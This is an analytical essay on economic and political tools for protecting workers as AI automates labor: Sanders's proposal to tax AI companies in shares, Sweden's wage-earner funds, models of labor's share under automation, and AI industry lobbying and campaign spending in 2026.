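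The bigger weakness is that most employers who replace people with AI are customers of AI companies. Suppose a bank replaces 5,000 employees with a model it rents from OpenAI. The bank doesn't sell AI, so it would have no public directors. Public directors at OpenAI could push for a higher price, which would raise the substitute cost and therefore the most pay the bank's employees could demand. But the bank could switch to a cheaper provider unless OpenAI's competitors raised their prices too, and the bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies.

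That ban makes sense because an owner of half of every major AI company could run a cartel that overcharged everyone, including hospitals and schools. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the public directors at every company would have the same goals. If the directors quietly coordinated, they might help workers who compete with AI but hurt people who use it.

### Disputes over fairness, legality and investment

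Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, music, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He considers this material a public resource, like Norway's oil, whose owners deserve a share of what it earns. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute rejects the comparison because Norway and Alaska set up their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

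Sanders has a reasonable case that people whose work trained AI deserve something for it. But that doesn't explain why the share should be half, or why a chipmaker that never trained a model on anyone's writing should give up as much as OpenAI. Much of the writing used to train AI also came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing.

A better argument for collecting the tax in shares is that companies can't avoid it by reporting low profits. The government also doesn't have to value a private company to collect half its shares. And shares can carry votes, which is what Sanders most wants. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund too, but Sanders told reporters that people also need "the ability to stand up and say no."

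The tax would face serious legal challenges. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Taxes don't normally count as takings, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Companies could argue that taking shares is no different. The Constitution also requires direct taxes on property to raise the same amount per resident in every state, which would be impractical for a tax on company stock. Excises are exempt from that rule, and the bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, but the amount a company owes depends on its stock, not on how much AI it sells.

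Investors would also have less reason to put money into AI companies. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and it sells new shares for $100 million. It must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $2.1 billion, of which the fund owns $1.05 billion and the new investors own $100 million. That leaves $950 million for the earlier private owners, who had $1 billion before the sale. They would agree to the sale only if the company could turn the $100 million into something worth at least $200 million.

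Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its stock market debut and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. Under this rule, the same sales would have moved about $58 billion from its existing private owners to the fund. Companies could borrow instead of selling shares, but a young company without profits can't raise nearly as much that way.

The bill makes it hard to escape the tax by moving a company's legal home abroad. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would still count as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. But these rules would not stop founders from starting the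 next AI company in London or Singapore, and they would have a strong reason to do so if they expected an American company to lose half its stock at $200 million in sales.

Republicans control Congress, and Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to become law. Like Casar's AI tax bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

### Narrower and slower equity taxes

As Faivre and Cen note, the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz argued for equity taxes, which companies pay in stock, before Sanders did. Their proposal would give the public part ownership of generative AI companies, whose systems produce text, images and other content. This narrower tax fits the argument about unpaid training data better than Sanders's does, because it leaves out chipmakers and most robot manufacturers. But it would also leave the public without votes in the companies that control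 the chips and data centers.

An equity tax can also be gradual. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have proposed that large companies in the world's biggest economies pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, in cash or in new shares. If a government took only shares and kept them all, it would own about 10% of each company after 50 years. A gradual tax would do much less harm to investment, but AI could transform the job market long before the public had enough votes to influence company decisions.

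Under any equity tax, a government could take nonvoting shares, like those Amazon holds in Anthropic. The shares would pay for a dividend and avoid political control of companies. The tax would then support incomes but add no new check on AI companies.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In the 1970s, Sweden's unions tried to win control of companies through gradual share issues. They had long bargained for equal pay for the same work at every company. This held down wages at the most profitable companies, whose owners kept the difference. In 1975 the union economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed that companies return some of this extra profit to workers as a group. LO, the confederation of Sweden's blue-collar unions, adopted the plan the next year.

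Each large company would issue new shares worth 20% of its yearly profit to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company, which could still invest it, and workers couldn't cash in the shares. The funds would own half of a company after

*years* = ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.2*r*)

where *r* is its yearly profit as a share of its value. A company with a 10% profit rate would reach that point in 35 years, and one with a 20% rate in about 18.

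Employers fought the plan hard, arguing that it would end private ownership of large companies and give enormous power to union leaders, who would represent both the owners and the employees. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost the 1976 election after 44 years in power, partly because of the funds and partly because of a dispute over nuclear power. In October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm. Even the Social Democratic finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, disliked the funds, and a photographer caught him writing a rude poem about them during the parliamentary debate.

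The law parliament passed that December was much weaker. Instead of requiring companies to issue shares, it set up five regional funds that bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. The government appointed their boards, which had a majority of employee representatives. Each fund could hold no more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. The funds received no new money after 1990 and never owned more than a few percent of the stock market. A center-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished them, and much of the money went to research foundations. The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 but did not bring the funds back.

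The funds show how hard it is for workers to win control of companies, but not how they would have used it, because the funds never controlled a major company. About 80% of Swedish employees belonged to unions in the early 1980s, compared with about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States today, and the Swedish unions still lost. The original plan also needed decades to work, and its opponents could stop it by winning just one or two elections. Sanders's bill would transfer half the votes within months, but a faster transfer gives owners even more reason to resist.

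Meidner's plan had one advantage over Sanders's bill. Unions would have held the votes, so a hostile government would have had to change the law to take them away, whereas under Sanders's bill it would only have to appoint new commissioners. But union control would make less sense if AI eliminated most jobs, because the unions would then represent only the few people still working.

### What a public veto can and can't do

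The US government already has a veto at one large company, U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the Trump administration demanded a "golden share," which carries no right to profits but lets the president block certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected and reportedly threatened to use the share. This pressure didn't depend on the workers going on strike, so it would have worked just as well if the company had been able to replace them with machines.

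Public votes in AI companies could have the same effect. Unlike a strike, a vote keeps its power as AI gets cheaper. A commission could refuse to approve a merger between two AI companies, or its directors could oppose the release of a model they considered dangerous, even if nobody outside the companies had labor to withhold.

But the power belongs to whoever appoints the people who vote. A president could use it to protect workers, but also to make AI companies help with surveillance or deny service to political opponents. Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which would help people notice abuse but wouldn't stop it. If the president and the leaders of Congress were abusing their power, controlling half the votes in every major AI company would give them more of it.

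The fund would also give the government a financial interest in AI's success. DeHaven warns that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, expects the government to make sure they never fail. The bill prohibits bailouts with the fund's money, but Congress could pay for them with other money.

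Voters would have mixed interests too. Suppose a new AI product would add $20 billion a year to the industry's profits and eliminate 300,000 jobs. If the companies paid out all the extra profit, the fund's half would come to about $30 a year per American. The commission could protect the 300,000 workers by blocking the product, but that would cost everyone else $30 a year. People might accept that once, but they would probably be less willing if they had lost their own jobs and lived largely on the payments.

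Giving some of the commission's seats to unions and state governments, or letting voters fill them directly, would make it harder for one party to control the votes. Congress could also give the commission golden shares, which carry a veto but no claim on profits, instead of half of each company's stock. This would discourage investment less, but without dividends to send people, the plan may be harder to get through Congress.

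## How the tools hold up as automation becomes complete

How long each of these policies works depends on how much the economy still needs human labor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares taxes, basic income and shared ownership at three stages of automation.

### From tool to full replacement

At the tool stage, someone has to operate the AI, as an architect operates drafting software. Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need a person. Under full automation, AI can do every essential task. Production requires physical capital at all three stages, which here includes buildings, robots and computer chips.

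Growiec and colleagues combine human and AI input into one total of cognitive work. If both have equal weight, people's share of the income from that work is

*share* = 1 / (1 + (*A*/*H*)^*s*)

where *H* is human input, *A* is AI input and *s* is the substitution parameter. If *s* is above zero, AI can do the work without people, and at 1 it replaces them perfectly. If *s* is below zero, neither can produce anything alone. Take a parameter of 0.5 and 100 times as much AI input as human input. The square root of 100 is 10, so people receive 1/11 of the income, or 9%.

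The same formula shows how much cognitive work the economy would lose if everyone went on strike:

| AI input compared with human input | Human share, *s* = 0.5 | Work lost in a strike, *s* = 0.5 | Human share, *s* = −0.5 | Work lost in a strike, *s* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 100 times larger | 9% | 17% | 91% | 100% |
| 10,000 times larger | 1% | 2% | 99% | 100% |

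When people and AI need each other, the result reverses. AI becomes plentiful, people become the scarce input, and a strike stops everything.

A small share can still be a lot of money. With a parameter of 0.5, people's pay would rise about 50-fold as AI input grew from equal to 10,000 times larger, provided there was enough equipment to go with it. Yet a strike by everyone would cost the economy only 2% of its cognitive work. People could be very rich and have almost no leverage. (If AI replaced people perfectly, their pay wouldn't rise at all.)

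Under partial automation, Growiec and colleagues expect people to move into the tasks AI can't do and eventually earn well there, because a growing amount of AI depends on their work. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a transition in which labor's share of income gradually falls toward zero. They differ because Growiec and colleagues assume the set of tasks AI can't do stays fixed at this stage, while Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to compete with people in nearly all cognitive work. If AI can never do some essential tasks, workers could recover much of their bargaining power on their own, and policies would only have to support them during the transition.

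### The case for universal basic capital

Full automation makes physical capital the scarce input, because software is easy to copy but the chips it runs on must be built. In the model, nearly all income therefore goes to the owners of equipment, and the shares of workers and AI software both fall toward zero.

Growiec and colleagues treat token taxes as taxes on software. They conclude that such taxes could reduce inequality for a while, but that in the long run there would be almost nothing left to tax. This may be too harsh. Part of what customers pay for tokens covers the chips that process them, so a real token tax would also reach some of the income from hardware. A company with a monopoly could also keep charging for software that costs almost nothing to copy.

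A basic income on its own leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor unchanged. If a worker with $20,000 in wages and an owner with $100,000 in capital income each get $10,000, the owner is still $80,000 ahead. If a 20% tax on the owner's income funds both payments, the gap falls to $60,000. The payment also has to grow with average income. If it started at 20% of average income and never rose, it would be worth only 3% of average income after 20 years of 10% annual growth.

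Growiec and colleagues favor either a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. That stake grows automatically with the economy. They suspect universal basic capital would also hold up better politically, because owners who pay a capital tax have reasons to hide assets, move them abroad and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits.

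Larsen and colleagues propose that countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than a tax, because they would have to pay before they built anything. A land tax is harder still to evade, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so it could replace only a small share of wages.

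Growiec and colleagues measure inequality but not power. In their model, taxing capital income at 100% and sharing the revenue equally gives everyone the same income as equal ownership would. They note that a few people would still own the capital under the tax. Those owners could decide what to build and where, and could threaten to stop building, while everyone else would depend on the government to keep collecting the tax.

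### Why promises lapse

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the best-known model of this commitment problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote. In the model, the rich hold power, but in some years the poor could successfully revolt. The rich can buy them off with money in those years, but they stop paying when the danger passes.

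If the poor know this, they will judge a promise by how often they expect to be dangerous. In a year when they could revolt, the promise is worth

*value* = *T* × (1 + *bq*/(1 − *b*))

where *T* is the yearly payment, *q* is the chance that they could revolt in any later year, and *b* is what a dollar next year is worth to them today. If the payment is $10,000 and *b* is 0.95, a payment they could count on every year would be worth $200,000. If they could revolt in half of all years, the promise is worth $105,000. At one year in ten it is worth $29,000, and if they will never be dangerous again, it is worth only the $10,000 they get now.

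Say a revolt would bring each poor person $60,000, net of the destruction. The promise from the rich will satisfy the poor only if they expect to be able to revolt in at least 26% of years. Otherwise the rich must offer something they can't easily take back. In the model that is the vote, because poor voters can then set the taxes themselves.

The history fits this account fairly well. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and riots in Hyde Park came shortly before the much larger extension of the vote in 1867. Germany had Europe's largest socialist party, so the threat of revolution was frequent and the elite's promises were more credible. It built a welfare state while a small elite kept control. In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction to the formal result about when elites choose each option,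 but the calculation about unreliable promises doesn't depend on that result.

AI could make the problem worse than it was in the nineteenth century, when the threat came and went and elites had to expect its return. If machines do both the work and the policing, *q* could fall to zero and stay there. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may give states much more influence over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for people to organize.

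Votes might not solve the problem either, because the model simply assumes that elites can't take them back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but an 1850 law took it from 2.8 million of them, and a coup followed in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* says that many Latin American coups aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. Voting rights lasted best where the new voters were also workers, taxpayers and potential soldiers.

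### Dividends, subsidies and reserved jobs

A citizens' dividend resembles the yearly payment in the model. If the government cuts it, as Alaska's did, recipients have nothing to withhold in response, so the dividend's value depends on threats from other sources.

Wage subsidies have a worse version of the problem, because cheaper AI makes the subsidies more expensive and also makes strikes less effective. The government would have the strongest reason to end the subsidies when workers were least able to stop it.

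Reserved jobs are different because the people who hold them can defend them. Train crews, for example, can strike against the repeal of a law that protects their jobs. This protection is limited, because a railroad that expects repeal can install driverless equipment in advance and switch over on the day the law ends. Still, in the model, dividends and subsidies rely on *q*, while some reserved jobs, especially those in the police and the army, help keep it above zero.

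### Whether owners would pay anyway

Owners might support a basic income even if nobody threatens them, because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) describes an economy in which AI has made skills worthless and the owners of technology hold all political power. People in this economy buy necessities first, and luxuries only if they have money left.

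Each owner wants a tax on profits just high enough for people to afford what that owner sells. Suppose people can afford ten goods without help, and the owners' technology halves the cost of making each one. The maker of the twelfth good would want a 33% tax to fund a basic income, while the maker of the fifth would want no tax because people already buy that good.

The result depends on which owners determine policy. People get a basic income if a luxury producer decides, but when owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities can prevent any redistribution. If the government can't collect enough tax, a luxury producer might prefer to restrict AI and keep skilled jobs, which would resemble reserving work for people.

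This gives some companies a reason to support redistribution, but it is a weak basis for anyone's income because many AI companies sell largely to other businesses, and at full automation those businesses might sell mostly to one another.

### Voters and AI money in 2026

How much influence voters have now is the best available evidence on whether people could still win lasting protection. AI companies are spending to shape policy. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.

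AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The largest network, Leading the Future, is backed by OpenAI's president and wants light regulation. Its rival, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, so not all of this money went toward opposing regulation.

Neither side gained much from this spending. Together they spent more than $20 million on one New York primary, where the candidate Public First supported lost to another who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's groups then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending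 had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money these networks and the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent in competitive races backed losers.

Voters weren't necessarily rejecting AI money, though. Most Republicans whom either network backed lost, which might simply reflect a bad year for Republicans.

Lobbying attracts less attention and may matter more. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

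These amounts are small compared with the taxes at stake. Under Casar's bill, a single company with $50 billion in AI revenue would owe $1.5 billion a year, more than eight times the $180 million the industry gave to political groups. If such a tax came close to passing, companies could afford to spend far more.

The public mostly wants more regulation. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to Common Dreams. In a June 2026 poll for the advocacy group Working Families Power, 73% of working-class voters worried that AI would cause job losses. Opinions like these don't always affect how people vote, but in November 2026 voters backed restrictions or bans on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across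 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

These voters were more directly worried about water, electricity and noise than about bargaining power. But the measures suggest that people can withhold permission to build even if they don't have jobs. If Growiec and colleagues are right that physical capital will become the scarce input, that permission will become more valuable. Companies can still look for a friendlier town or country, and a state government can overrule local bans.

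All of this happened while unemployment was around 4% and most adults still worked and paid taxes. It shows that voters have influence now, when they also have other kinds of leverage.

### Acting early

People can bargain for lasting protection only while they still have leverage, and they may lose it soon. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI models doubles every six months. If AI input started equal to human input and grew at that rate, with a substitution parameter of 0.5, the human share of income from cognitive work would fall from 50% to 11% in three years and 3% in five. Over the same five years, a yearly tax of 0.2% of companies' stock would give the public about 1% of that stock. Computing power is only a rough guide to AI's economic contribution, so the real decline could be much slower, but relying on policies that take decades to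 work is risky.

What people win matters as much as how early they win it. South Korea redistributed half its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter around 1950, when both governments feared communist revolts. Both countries stayed fairly equal for decades without democracy. Farmers who owned land didn't need the government to renew a payment every year. But the communist threat also lasted for decades, and both governments needed their people's labor, so we can't tell from these cases whether the land reforms would have survived without those pressures.

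Early action also creates the means to collect taxes later. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that ruling elites may avoid building an effective tax system because others could use it to redistribute their wealth. Building that system early is a better reason for a 2% or 3% AI tax than the tax's effect on wages. Even a small tax would require companies to report their AI revenue and the government to train people who can check it.

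### Triggers, constitutions and many owners

Under the automatic trigger in Casar's bill, the tax would rise with unemployment unless opponents passed a new law to prevent the increase. A trigger based on labor's share of income would also respond to pay cuts, which unemployment figures don't measure. One percentage point of US national income is roughly $320 billion, or about $940 per person. A dividend that returned half of any further fall in labor's share would therefore rise by about $470 per person for each percentage point of the fall.

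A legislature can ignore a formula, as Alaska's has done since 2017. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes automatic stabilizers, voting rights and constitutional social rights as ways to make redistribution credible. It adds that redistribution lasts only as long as people keep doing the political work that sustains it.

Constitutional protection is much harder to remove. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states, so any 13 states could block a repeal. But the same rule makes such protection very hard to win. Entrenching details that may soon be out of date, such as a list of reserved jobs or a tax on tokens, would also be a mistake. A right to a fixed share of capital income would stay relevant longer, but it would still depend on judges enforcing it and officials obeying their rulings.

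Spreading ownership across many holders gives more people something definite to defend. A new government could abolish Sweden's wage-earner funds without taking anything from anyone's personal account. Canceling 200 million accounts would probably provoke more resistance, though governments have taken over private pension accounts before.

People can also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply during an economic crisis, and a small group of insiders and financiers gained control of much of the economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that universal basic capital works only if people can't transfer or accumulate their holdings. But an owner who can't sell has one less way to put pressure on a company.

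*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of giving people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labor. One possibility is to change the permit plan so that citizens, instead of the state, hold the permits to run robots and chips, and companies have to rent them every year. One person's refusal to rent would make no difference, but an organized group with 30% of the permits could shut down 30% of the machines, even if its members had no jobs. The permits would work only if the government kept stopping companies from running machines without them, so citizens would need to set up the system while the government still depended on them.
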